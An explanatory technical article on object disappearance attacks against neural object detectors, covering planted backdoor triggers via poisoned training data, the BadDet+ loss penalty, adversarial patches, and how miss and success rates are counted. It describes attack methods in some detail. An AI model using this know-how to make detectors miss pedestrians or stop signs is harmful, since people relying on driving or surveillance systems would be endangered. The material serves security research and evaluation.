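# Object disappearance attacks: triggers that make a detector miss an object, and how the misses are measured

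## How a detector finds an object, and how it can be made to miss one

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class label, such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detection is harder than image classification, where the program always gives the whole image exactly one label. A detector must also determine how many objects the image contains, which may be zero. Driver-assistance systems, surveillance cameras and robots rely on detectors to locate the people, vehicles and signs around them.

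An object disappearance attack makes a detector return no box for an object in full view of the camera. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the detector's training so that a chosen pattern or everyday object, called the trigger, later causes a miss. In a patch attack, the attacker does not alter the training, but computes and prints a pattern that suppresses the output of a normal detector. Both attacks work by lowering certain scores inside the detector, which are explained next.

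### From image to boxes

Most detectors propose far more boxes than there are objects and then throw nearly all of them away. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, introduced the YOLO family of detectors with a simple version of this scheme. Their network lays a 7 × 7 grid over the image and each cell proposes two boxes, which makes 98 candidates. Every candidate has a position, a size and a box confidence, which should be zero if the cell holds no object. Each cell also has a probability for every class, on the assumption that some object is there. The score of a candidate for a given class is the product:

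score = Pr(class, given an object) × Pr(object) × expected overlap with the real object

A score can therefore be low because the detector finds little sign of any object, or because it finds an object but little sign of this class. An attacker can target either factor.

The detector then discards any candidate that scores below a fixed confidence threshold. Whoever deploys the detector picks this value, and practice varies a good deal. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) used 0.1 for YOLO v2, whose default they give as 0.25. Their copy of another detector, Faster R-CNN, had a default of 0.8. A low threshold catches more real objects but also lets in more spurious boxes.

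The boxes that pass often include several around the same object, since neighbouring cells respond to it too. Non-maximum suppression removes these duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the next-highest-scoring box left. The detector outputs the remaining boxes.

A detector is harder to fool than a classifier because it considers many candidate boxes in each image. YOLO v2, as Eykholt and colleagues describe it, uses a 19 × 19 grid with five boxes per cell, or 1,805 candidates per image. To make a stop sign disappear, an attacker has to suppress every candidate that would otherwise detect it, because the detector still finds the sign if even one of them remains.

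### One-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors

YOLO is a one-stage detector, which means a single pass through the network produces both boxes and class scores. This makes it fast, and the 2015 version already processed 45 images per second. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe the family as the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry in *Ultralytics YOLO26*. Their company, Ultralytics, develops the recent versions.

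Two-stage detectors first find regions that might contain an object, then classify them. *Faster R-CNN* (2015) introduced the best-known design, also called Faster R-CNN. It starts from anchors, which are preset boxes of various sizes and shapes spread over the image. There can be about 20,000 of them (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, *ODPure*, 2026). A region proposal network gives each anchor an "objectness" score and adjusts its coordinates, as *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) explains. The second stage classifies the promising regions. The detector can miss an object at either stage, because the proposal network scores its region too low or because the classifier labels the region as background.

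Transformer detectors do not use anchors. A transformer is a network in which any part of the input can influence how every other part is processed. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, the first widely used transformer detector. DETR has a fixed number of slots, called object queries, well above the usual number of objects in a picture. Each slot returns either a box with a class or the label "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one slot, and the remaining slots learn to return "no object". Because this training penalises duplicates, DETR does not need non-maximum suppression. DINO, a later refinement, chooses better starting queries and trains partly by recovering real boxes from deliberately distorted copies.

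These designs have since become less distinct. YOLO26, the 2026 version, by default returns at most 300 detections and skips non-maximum suppression, as DETR does. It also keeps an optional dense output with 8,400 candidates, which still needs non-maximum suppression but is usually slightly more accurate.

Every detector design has an ordinary way to report that no object is present. DETR has a "no object" label, and Faster R-CNN has a background class. Many one-stage detectors have neither and give all classes a low score where the image is empty. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) builds on this observation, since an attacker can make an object disappear without teaching the detector a new kind of output. The attacker only has to make the detector respond to a real object as it already responds to an empty region.

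### Scoring a detector

To measure accuracy, researchers compare the detector's boxes with the ground truth, the boxes and classes that human annotators marked. They measure how closely two boxes match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box were 50 pixels too far to the right, the IoU would be 0.33. A common rule requires an IoU of at least 0.5, so only the first prediction would count as a match.

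A true positive is a predicted box that matches a real object and has the right class. A false positive is a box that matches nothing, has the wrong class, or duplicates a box that has already matched. A false negative is a real object that no prediction matches. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, give the standard formulas, where TP, FP and FN are the counts of each:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

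recall = TP / (TP + FN)

If a street scene contains ten pedestrians and the detector returns nine boxes, eight of them correct, then precision is 8/9, or 0.89, and recall is 8/10, or 0.8. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 0.2. A disappearance attack lowers recall but need not affect precision, because a missing box does not count as an incorrect one.

Both figures depend on the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) removes that dependence by ranking all the boxes of one class by score, lowering the threshold step by step, and measuring the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. Suppose there are three pedestrians and the detector outputs three boxes, scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The first and last boxes are correct and the middle one is spurious. Precision is 1 when recall reaches one third, and 2/3 when recall reaches two thirds. Recall goes no higher because the third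 pedestrian has no box. Adding up the steps gives an AP of 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.56. Without the spurious box, AP would be 0.67. False alarms as well as misses can therefore lower AP, which makes it a doubtful measure of disappearance.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. For mAP@50, a match requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while mAP@50:95 is the average of mAP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

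### A pedestrian with and without a trigger

In an invented example, one pedestrian stands in the road, and the detector produces three candidate boxes for the class "person". The confidence threshold is 0.5, and boxes A and B overlap almost completely.

| Candidate | Score without trigger | Result | Score with trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | Stays in the output | 0.21 | Below threshold |
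| B | 0.88 | Passes the threshold, then drops out as a duplicate of A | 0.17 | Below threshold |
| C | 0.41 | Below threshold | 0.06 | Below threshold |

Without the trigger, the detector returns box A with a score of 0.92. The box matches the ground truth, so there is one true positive and recall is 1. With the trigger, no candidate reaches 0.5, so non-maximum suppression receives no boxes and the output is empty. The pedestrian becomes a false negative and recall falls to 0. The detector gives no error message, and the software that plans the car's path receives the same output as it would for an empty road.

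If the trigger lowered only box A's score, the detector would no longer discard box B as a duplicate and would return the pedestrian at 0.88, so the attack must also suppress the other boxes around the pedestrian. If the operator had set the threshold at 0.15, the detector would return box A even with the trigger present. Whether the detector misses an object therefore depends on the threshold, but an operator cannot simply lower it to be safe, because the detector would then report many objects that do not exist.

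The invented scores are in a realistic range. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) reports backdoor experiments in which the boxes that vanished had average confidence scores below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 for the same class without a trigger.

In DETR, one slot would normally detect the pedestrian while the others return "no object". A successful attack makes that slot return "no object" too, and keeps any other slot from detecting the pedestrian.

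### Planted triggers and adversarial patches

A planted trigger works because the detector has learned to respond to it. In the disappearance attack of Chan and colleagues, the attacker takes a share of the training images, adds a small chessboard pattern to each person in them, and deletes those people's boxes from the annotations. A detector trained on this data learns to find people but to return nothing for those with the chessboard on them. On ordinary pictures it performs about as well as a clean model, one whose training nobody tampered with, so a routine accuracy test would not expose the attack. The same pattern has almost no effect on a clean model, so it does not work simply by obscuring the person.

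Since the association comes from training, the attacker is free to choose what the trigger looks like. Liu and colleagues used a coffee mug.

An adversarial patch works on a normal detector. The attacker searches for a pattern to which the detector already responds badly. Eykholt and colleagues attacked stop sign detection by repeatedly adjusting the colours of a poster, or of two stickers, to lower the highest "stop sign" score in any candidate box. They placed and rotated the sign at random during the search, because their early patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the image. The resulting patterns look like graffiti or odd lighting. The search determines their appearance, within the limits the attacker sets on shape and position.

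The two routes demand different kinds of access, and papers on backdoors also differ among themselves:

- **Training data.** Chan and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a dataset with some altered images and labels, and who has no access to the training that follows. This is data poisoning, which Zeng and colleagues still treat as the primary route in 2026.
- **The training process.** Dunnett and colleagues let the attacker change the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise. They acknowledge that this is a stronger assumption. Their defence of it is that developers often outsource training to cloud services or start from other people's pretrained models.
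- **A downloaded model.** In the work of Liu and colleagues, and in that of Lu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *AnywhereDoor*, the attacker trains the whole detector and offers it for download. The victim installs it because training one from scratch is expensive.
- **Only the scene.** Eykholt and colleagues assume an attacker who can put something on a physical sign but cannot touch the camera, the software or the training.

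These attacks are difficult in different ways, so the list does not rank them from hard to easy. The patch attacker controls the least but may need to know the most about the detector. Eykholt and colleagues computed their patterns with full knowledge of YOLO v2's internals, then tested how well the same patterns worked against Faster R-CNN. A backdoor attacker can skip this calculation at the time of the attack, but must have entered the supply chain months earlier and still has to bring the trigger into the camera's view.

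Some triggers also require the attacker to alter the image between the camera and the detector. Lu and colleagues, for example, repeat a faint pattern across the entire image, which nobody could do by attaching something to a pedestrian. An attacker with that much control over a car's video feed could attack the car in other ways. How serious a result is therefore depends heavily on whether the trigger can exist as a physical object.

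### Where the names come from

Eykholt and colleagues introduced the term "Disappearance Attack" in 2018 for their posters and stickers. They also introduced a "Creation Attack", which makes a detector report a stop sign where there is none. Later work on patches often calls disappearance attacks "hiding" or "evasion" attacks.

The terms for backdoor attacks on detectors come from Chan and colleagues, who defined four attack goals in 2022. An object generation attack produces a box for an object that does not exist. A regional misclassification attack changes the class of the object next to the trigger, and a global misclassification attack changes the class of every object in the image. In both kinds of misclassification, the object keeps its box, so the detector still reports that something is there. An object disappearance attack, which many papers shorten to ODA, makes the detector miss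 the object. Zeng and colleagues merge the two misclassification goals, leaving three.

The word "targeted" is more confusing because it has two meanings. In the backdoor literature, a targeted disappearance attack removes objects of one chosen class, such as people, while an untargeted one removes objects of any class. The attack of Chan and colleagues is targeted in this sense. Eykholt and colleagues call their attack untargeted, although it applies only to stop signs. They appear to follow the older usage from image classification, where an attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

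Even within the backdoor literature, "untargeted" has two meanings. Dunnett and colleagues use it for attacks in which the detector should miss any object carrying the trigger but still report its neighbours. Lu and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues, use it for attacks in which one trigger should make the detector miss every object in the image. A success rate for the first kind is a poor guide to the second, since a detector could reliably miss one marked pedestrian and still report everyone else on the street.

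## Disappearance compared with mislabelling: what the theory says

An attacked object may vanish or change class, but it may also get two boxes with different labels, or keep its label with a box that is misplaced or too small. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for sorting detection errors, separates such cases by IoU. It classes a box with the wrong class and an IoU of at least 0.5 as a classification error, and a box with the right class and an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 as a localisation error. If the object has no such box, the detector has missed it.

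The table below applies these distinctions to a car ahead and to a stop sign, assuming that the driving software uses the detector's boxes as given and has no radar, lidar or map to correct them.

| Outcome | Score at an IoU of 0.5 | What is left of a car ahead | What is left of a stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box | One false negative | Nothing; the road looks empty | No reason to stop |
| One box, wrong class | One false negative, one false positive | An obstacle of the right size in the right place, with a misleading label | No reason to stop, and perhaps a false instruction |
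| Two boxes, one right and one wrong | One true positive, one false positive | An obstacle with two conflicting labels | The stop sign, next to a sign that does not exist |
| Displaced or shrunken box | A true positive if the IoU is still 0.5 or more; otherwise one false negative and one false positive | An obstacle at the wrong position or distance | Usually still a reason to stop |

For the car, a wrong label is normally much less dangerous than no box. A car reported as a truck is still an obstacle that the software can brake for. But the label can still matter. Raj and Arora (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, give the example of a small sticker on an ambulance that makes a detector report an ordinary vehicle, so that other cars no longer give way to it. A stop sign, by contrast, matters only for what it means, so if the detector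 reports it as a speed limit sign, the car fails to stop, just as it would with no box, and may also speed up.

A displaced box is the hardest of these outcomes to notice. *ShrinkBox* (2025) gives an example in which the attacker cuts the area of a car's box by 34%. If the smaller box lies inside the true one, the IoU is 0.66 and the usual rule counts it as correct, though the estimated distance to a car can be wrong by almost 8 metres. A failed disappearance attack can also leave displaced boxes. Dunnett and colleagues reran an earlier attack that shrinks the annotated boxes to zero size instead of deleting them, and often found phantom boxes next to the objects that should have vanished.

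### Background as the wrong class

To plant a misclassification, Chan and colleagues change the class of each marked object in the training data and leave its box coordinates alone. To plant a disappearance, they delete the object's whole entry. Dunnett and colleagues argue that the detector still learns almost the same thing in both cases. Either attack has to suppress the boxes that fit the object well and confidently give its true class. A misclassification attack then has to replace them with boxes that give the attacker's class, while a disappearance attack leaves nothing in their place. Since detectors can already mark a region as empty, a disappearance attack is a misclassification attack whose target class is "background".

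*Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) already noted that the label a detector gives to a box may be background. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) built on this idea with an attack called Blinding, which is meant to make every object in an image vanish. Training lowers the detector's estimate of the probability that any region of a triggered image contains an object, and spreads the class probabilities so that no class stands out. The attack therefore lowers both factors of the YOLO score.

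Mistakes that detectors make without an attacker also offer some support. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced missed objects to the part of the detector that failed, using COCO, a standard collection of photographs with 80 classes of everyday objects. Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of the objects, and RetinaNet, a one-stage detector with anchors, missed 32.7%. About 58% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 78% of RetinaNet's happened because the detector mistook a well-placed box for background. Confusion with another class caused only 12% and 10%. A disappearance attack therefore pushes a detector towards the mistake it already makes most often, at least on this kind of picture. In a robot's photographs of household objects from unusual angles, confusion between classes was the main cause of misses.

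Disappearance is not always equivalent to mislabelling an object as "background". In Faster R-CNN, about a fifth of the misses on COCO occurred because the region proposal network produced no suitable region for the classifier to label.

Background is also far more common than any other class. Miller and colleagues count 163,206 anchor boxes for RetinaNet in a single 640 × 480 pixel image, nearly all of them on background. An attacker who deletes one pedestrian from the annotations changes the training label for only a few of these boxes. Dunnett and colleagues argue that this weak signal gets lost among the many genuine background boxes, which makes disappearance harder to plant by data poisoning than misclassification.

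Poisoned data can also teach a detector to miss objects even without the trigger. A detector that stops reporting buses will miss every bus with a trigger, but it has learned nothing about the trigger. Raj and Arora found this problem in a baseline method that adjusts only a detector's text input. On pictures of vehicles, it had a perfect disappearance score, yet the average precision for the attacked class was 78.57 both with and without the trigger.

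### The BadDet+ penalty

BadDet+, the attack of Dunnett and colleagues, strengthens the signal by adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = detection loss + λ × P

P = Σ −log[1 − σ(z − τ)]

The sum runs over pairs of a real object that carries the trigger and a predicted box whose IoU with that object exceeds a set threshold. For each pair, z is the logit of the object's true class, the raw score that the network gives before converting it into a probability. A logit above the constant τ counts as confident. The sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the detector's normal training.

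The penalty for one pair equals log(1 + e^(z − τ)), and its slope with respect to z is simply σ(z − τ). The slope determines how hard each training step pushes the logit down. Some values show the pattern:

| z − τ | Penalty | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

A confident correct prediction on a triggered object gets nearly the full gradient. Once the logit is well below τ, the gradient is almost zero, and training can concentrate on the boxes that still detect the object. Dunnett and colleagues call the penalty a log-barrier and compare it to a wall. That description is a little strong, because the penalty rises steadily instead of jumping at τ. Its slope never exceeds 1, and it becomes infinite only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logit reaches.

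The formula above suits detectors that score each class separately, such as YOLO and DINO. In Faster R-CNN, the class probabilities must sum to 1, so the penalty uses the log-odds of the true class against all the others combined. The push has the same shape.

The penalty only lowers the true class's score. The normal detection loss and the poisoned annotations determine what the detector outputs instead. The detector learns to mislabel the object if the annotations give it another class, and to return nothing for the object if the annotations leave it out.

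### What the theorem proves

Dunnett and colleagues also give a theorem, which states that the penalty is sufficient to plant a backdoor. The main step concerns a linear classification head, in which the logit is a weighted sum of features, z = w · h. Here h is the list of features that the network has extracted for a box, and w is the list of weights for the true class. The slope of the penalty with respect to w is σ(z − τ)h. Training moves w in the opposite direction, so the penalty changes the logit at the rate

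−λ σ(z − τ) ‖h‖²

where ‖h‖² is the squared length of the feature list. None of the three factors can be negative, so the penalty can only push the logit down.

The theorem assumes that the head is linear with a convex loss (one without misleading local minima), that the trigger's features appear only when the trigger is present, and that these features are uncorrelated with those of clean images. Under these assumptions, wherever training settles, the true-class logit of triggered objects is below τ and predictions on clean objects are unchanged "to first order", meaning apart from smaller effects that the approximation ignores. If the network also responds the same way to a pattern regardless of its position and size, the effect carries over to new trigger positions and sizes.

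Real detectors meet these conditions only roughly. The derivation holds the features fixed, but the experiments fine-tuned deep networks, whose features can change. It also fixes the set of boxes that overlap the object, although boxes move during training. A trigger may well share features with the object, as when a blue square is placed on a blue traffic sign. The argument shows which way the penalty pushes the logit, but not how large λ must be, or how visible the trigger must be, for the logit to fall below τ.

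Another limitation, especially for disappearance, is that the result for the logit is an average over triggered boxes. The average can be below τ while one box stays above it, and one box is enough to detect the object.

The claim about clean images held only partly. Clean mAP on COCO fell from 39.2 to 37.99 for FCOS, a one-stage detector without anchors, from 37.0 to 36.07 for Faster R-CNN, and from 50.4 to 44.43 for DINO. The penalty may not have caused the larger drop, since all the other attacks that Dunnett and colleagues tried on DINO also reduced its accuracy on COCO. They fairly describe the theory as a "lightweight" analysis meant to build intuition, and the evidence that the attack works on real networks comes from the experiments.

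### Every box, or only one

A disappearance attack has to suppress every candidate box around an object. There are usually hundreds or thousands of these boxes, according to *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019), a study of adversarial patches. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) describes the same difficulty for two-stage detectors, where the final result may still be correct if an attack disturbs only some of the proposed regions.

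The method Miller and colleagues use to sort missed objects makes the asymmetry exact. They attribute a miss to misclassification if at least one well-placed box scores above the threshold for some other class, and to background only if every well-placed box scores below the threshold for every class.

Suppose that ten well-placed boxes surround a pedestrian and that a trigger suppresses each one independently with probability 0.95. The chance that all ten are suppressed is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. A trigger that gave each box a wrong label with the same probability would almost always produce at least one wrong label. Real boxes around one object share most of their pixels and tend to fail together, so the actual gap between the two attacks is smaller.

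This explains why losses for disappearance cover many boxes at once. Wu and colleagues sum a penalty over all the candidate boxes, but set the penalty to zero for any box whose score is already well below the threshold, so that the patch is optimized only against the rest. The fading slope in BadDet+ has much the same effect.

Mislabelling is easy in this sense only if the attacker is content to add a wrong label and leave the true one in place. To replace the true label, the attack must also suppress every box that still gives the true class, which is most of what a disappearance attack has to do.

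### Retained labels and the true detection rate

Dunnett and colleagues found that this happens often. The usual success rate for misclassification is the share of attacked objects for which the detector returns the attacker's class, whatever else it returns. They therefore added a second measure, the true detection rate (TDR), which is the share of attacked objects for which the detector still returns the original class in a box with an IoU of at least 0.5. A misclassification attack that replaces the original label has a high success rate and a low TDR.

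BadDet, the misclassification attack of Chan and colleagues, was rerun and compared with BadDet+ on COCO and on the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset, a collection of street photographs. All figures are percentages, and the traffic sign figures are averages over fixed trigger positions.

| Images and detector | BadDet success | BadDet TDR | BadDet+ success | BadDet+ TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, FCOS | 99.45 | 75.94 | 99.28 | 2.78 |
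| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 99.48 | 44.74 | 99.45 | 3.18 |
| COCO, DINO | 99.26 | 58.34 | 97.27 | 1.54 |
| Traffic signs, FCOS | 93.25 | 34.46 | 96.41 | 6.75 |
| Traffic signs, Faster R-CNN | 95.74 | 85.74 | 97.77 | 4.12 |
| Traffic signs, DINO | 94.05 | 5.77 | 95.74 | 2.00 |
| Traffic signs, YOLOv5 | 96.57 | 3.14 | 91.97 | 7.54 |

For FCOS on COCO, BadDet has a success rate of 99.45%, but the detector still returned the true class for 75.94% of the objects, so at least 75.39% must have had both the true label and the wrong one. Non-maximum suppression does not remove the extra box, because it compares only boxes of the same class. Software that brakes for any "person" box would still have braked for most of the people among these objects.

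Dunnett and colleagues count a disappearance as successful when the detector no longer returns the original class, so their success rate for disappearance is 100% minus the TDR. By this measure, BadDet's misclassification attack made the true class disappear for only 24.06% of the objects in the FCOS test. A drawback of this definition is that it also counts an object as having disappeared when the detector returns it with the wrong label, which makes little practical difference for a stop sign but matters for a car.

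The penalty brought the TDR below 8% in every row of the table. It improved on plain BadDet except on YOLOv5, where plain BadDet did better on both measures even though the penalty is sufficient in theory. Dunnett and colleagues suggest that YOLOv5's normal loss already penalises the true class strongly on relabelled objects, and that the extra penalty pushes the model's outputs to extremes.

### How matching in training changes the result

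During training, a rule assigns predictions to real objects. Under one-to-many matching, which Faster R-CNN and FCOS use, several overlapping predictions learn to detect the same object, leaving many confident duplicates for non-maximum suppression to remove. *End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network* (2020) reports that FCOS lost 28.4 points of mAP without that step. To remove the true label, an attacker has to deal with all of these duplicates.

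DETR and DINO use one-to-one matching, which assigns a single prediction to each object during training. The training algorithm chooses the pairing with the lowest total cost, as *MDS-DETR* (2026) explains, and that cost has to include the class scores to prevent duplicate detections. In *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found that detectors trained with one-to-one matching by location alone still produced duplicates, which went away when the matching cost also included the class.

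One-to-one matching may help a misclassification attack because, once the attacker has relabelled an object, it favours the prediction that already leans towards the wrong class. A neighbouring prediction that still leans towards the true class goes unmatched, and training pushes it towards background. Dunnett and colleagues similarly argue that one-to-one matching concentrates the loss on one prediction, while one-to-many matching spreads it over several and weakens the pressure on each.

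The traffic sign results fit this well. BadDet left the true label on 5.77% of the signs with DINO, but on 34.46% with FCOS and 85.74% with Faster R-CNN. Even poisoning all the eligible training images left some of the true labels in place with FCOS and Faster R-CNN.

The COCO results do not fit this explanation. DINO kept the true label on 58.34% of the objects, compared with 44.74% for Faster R-CNN, although only DINO uses one-to-one matching. Something else must matter too, perhaps the number of classes or how crowded the pictures are, but the experiments do not separate these factors.

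YOLOv5 is also a doubtful example, so its low TDR is weak evidence for the matching account. Dunnett and colleagues group it with DINO as a one-to-one detector, but *YOLOv10* (2024) describes YOLO models as usually assigning several predictions to each object, and *High-Performance Fine Defect Detection in Artificial Leather* (2023) gives two or three for YOLOv5.

Dunnett and colleagues' other explanation, the loss function, seems more plausible for YOLOv5. DINO and FCOS use focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the detector already handles well. YOLOv5 uses binary cross-entropy, which still penalises even a modest probability for the original class. The loss function cannot fully explain the results either, because DINO uses focal loss and still had a low TDR on traffic signs.

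A cleaner test would change only the matching rule, which recent YOLO models make possible. YOLOv10 trains a one-to-one and a one-to-many output together on the same underlying network. According to Jocher and colleagues, YOLO26 lets the operator choose between the two when running the detector. If the matching account is right, the same poisoned model should keep more true labels with the one-to-many output than with the one-to-one. Dunnett and colleagues did not test YOLOv10 or YOLO26.

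## How missed detections are counted

Two papers can report different success rates for the same trigger, detector and pictures, even when the detector misses exactly the same objects. In a hypothetical test, a backdoored detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians without the trigger. With the trigger on every pedestrian, it finds 27, all among those 90. The success rate is 73%, 63% or 70%, depending on which misses one counts and what one divides them by.

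### Recall and miss rate at a fixed threshold

The simplest measure is recall at a fixed confidence threshold. In the invented test, the trigger lowers recall from 90/100 (0.90) to 27/100 (0.27), which raises the miss rate from 0.10 to 0.73.

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) measured how much patches lowered YOLOv2's recall at a fixed detection threshold. They chose the threshold at the point where the detector's precision-recall curve on unaltered pictures crosses a diagonal line, which gave 0.4, and used it for every patch. Recall was 100% without a patch, 87.14% with a random-noise patch and 26.46% with their best patch. They treated the loss of recall as the share of a surveillance system's alarms that the patch would prevent. Setting the threshold on unaltered pictures is sensible because a real operator would have chosen it before the attack.

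YOLOv2 scored 100% on the unaltered pictures because Thys and colleagues used its own boxes on those pictures as ground truth. People it missed there are not counted, and a lamp post that it mistook for a person would count as a person. *DePatch* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *DAP* (Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, 2023) use the same shortcut in their digital tests. In the invented test, this shortcut would remove ten pedestrians from the count, and the attack would then lower recall from 90/90 to 27/90, or 30%.

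When misses are counted against human annotations, the miss rate can be high even without an attack, so a miss rate under attack means little unless the paper also gives the rate without the attack. *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2019) used a threshold of 0.99 to keep false alarms rare. At that threshold, its detector found 73.4% of the faces in the easy part of the test set but only 22.5% of the faces in the whole set, which is a miss rate of 77.5% without any patch.

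### Three success rates from one test

Let N be the number of pedestrians, F the number the detector finds without the trigger, and T the number it finds with the trigger.

| What counts as a success | Formula | Invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Any miss, out of all objects | (N − T) / N | 73/100 = 73% |
| A new miss, out of all objects | (F − T) / N | 63/100 = 63% |
| A new miss, out of the objects found before | (F − T) / F | 63/90 = 70% |

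Dunnett and colleagues count any miss, so their success rate for disappearance is the same as a miss rate. Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) also count any miss in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, where they tried to hide snacks and fruit from the cameras of an unstaffed shop. Chan and colleagues count only new misses, including boxes whose confidence drops from above 0.5 to below it. They divide these by the number of boxes of the attacked class in the clean test data, which gives a rate of 63%. Using the clean detections as ground truth instead gives 70%.

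Counting any miss credits the attacker with ten pedestrians whom the detector would have missed anyway. If the detector had stopped finding pedestrians altogether, the success rate would be 100% even though the trigger did nothing. Dividing the new misses by all 100 pedestrians understates the attack's success, since an attack that hid everyone would score only 90%. The 70% figure is the closest to what most readers will take "success rate" to mean, which is how often the trigger hides someone whom the detector would otherwise have found. But it makes detectors hard to compare, because it covers only the pedestrians that each detector finds without the trigger. For a weak detector, those might be only the 50 nearest.

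Ordinary misses probably inflate Dunnett and colleagues' figures more for some sets of pictures than for others. On traffic signs, one earlier attack on Faster R-CNN had a success rate of 0.00% with randomly placed triggers, so the detector must have found practically every sign in that test. On COCO, the lowest success rate for any attack and detector was 28.65%, which could include a fair number of objects that the detector would have missed without a trigger.

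The formulas are also correct only if the trigger never makes the detector find an object it would otherwise miss. Suppose that three of the 27 pedestrians found with the trigger were among the ten missed without it. The detector then still finds only 24 of the original 90, which makes 66 new misses, but subtracting the totals gives 63. An accurate count requires comparing the two runs pedestrian by pedestrian.

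### Controls for occlusion

The backdoor may not have caused all 63 new misses. A trigger covers part of the pedestrian, and any detector can miss a person who is partly hidden. The control is to run a clean model on the same pictures, with the same trigger in the same place and at the same size.

Suppose the clean model also finds 90 pedestrians without the trigger and loses 4 of them when the trigger is pasted on. Then about 4 of the 63 new misses are due to occlusion and about 59 to the backdoor, which is 66% of the 90 pedestrians instead of 70%. This is an estimate, because the backdoored detector might not have lost the same four pedestrians to occlusion.

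Chan and colleagues ran this control and found success rates below 5% on clean models and from 55.3% to 80.0% on backdoored ones. Occlusion matters more when the attack is weak. When they chose sheep as the class to hide and poisoned 1% of the images, the success rate was 37.2% on the backdoored detector and 4.7% on the clean one, so occlusion could account for about an eighth of the backdoored detector's success rate.

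An adversarial patch needs a different control, since the detector it attacks is already a clean model. The control is usually a patch of random noise with the same size and position. In the experiments of Thys and colleagues, noise lowered recall by 12.86 points. One of their weaker patches, optimised only to lower the class score, lowered recall by 22.42 points, so noise would have produced more than half of that drop.

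The results of Na and colleagues show how much the control can affect the interpretation of missed detections. The table gives the percentage of objects their detectors missed in digital tests, with noise and with a patch they optimised from a plain grey square.

| Objects and detector | Noise | Optimised patch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snacks, YOLOv5 | 33.6 | 91.1 | 57.5 |
| Snacks, Faster R-CNN | 65.7 | 73.7 | 8.0 |
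| Fruit, YOLOv5 | 39.4 | 95.1 | 55.7 |
| Fruit, Faster R-CNN | 70.4 | 92.2 | 21.8 |

After subtracting the effect of noise, the attack on fruit is more than twice as strong against YOLOv5 as against Faster R-CNN, though without that correction it looks almost equally strong against both. On snacks, the patch affects Faster R-CNN only eight points more than noise does.

The control has to match the conditions of the attack. When Na and colleagues put printed noise in front of a real camera, YOLOv5 failed to identify the snack in 4 of 150 frames and the fruit in 2. The digital rates were much higher, at 33.6% and 39.4%, though the camera test used just one snack and one fruit. The control result also depends on the choice of pictures. Cheng and colleagues found that with a noise patch, average precision for people was 96.23 on a set of pedestrian photographs but 89.18 on COCO, where many people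 are only partly in view.

### Average precision of the attacked class

In the hypothetical test, if the detector returns no spurious boxes, average precision (AP) for pedestrians is 0.90 without the trigger and 0.27 with it. These values equal recall, but AP can differ from recall when the detector returns spurious boxes.

Yang and colleagues argue that AP is unsuitable for judging patches, partly because it depends on the order of the scores and ignores their size. Suppose the 90 correct boxes score between 0.60 and 0.95, and a trigger halves every score in the test, including those of any spurious boxes. The correct boxes now score between 0.30 and 0.475, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 returns none of them and misses all 100 pedestrians. But the order of the boxes hasn't changed, so precision at each level of recall is the same and AP is still 0.90. This result requires the evaluator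 to rank the low-scoring boxes too, because AP is 0 if everything below 0.5 is discarded first.

The results of Chan and colleagues may contain a milder case of this. In three of their four experiments, AP for people fell by 80%, 65% and 57%, close to the success rates of 80.0%, 67.3% and 57.4%. In the fourth, with YOLOv3 on PASCAL VOC, a smaller set of photographs, AP fell by only 34% although the success rate was 55.3%. One explanation is that many boxes dropped below 0.5 confidence but still ranked above most of the spurious ones. They would then count as vanished in the success rate while still contributing to AP.

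AP can also fall when no pedestrian has disappeared. Suppose the detector still finds the 90 pedestrians but also outputs a phantom box for each one, with a slightly higher score than the correct box. Precision is then one half at each correct detection, and AP drops from 0.90 to 0.45. With ten such phantom boxes per pedestrian, AP drops to 0.08.

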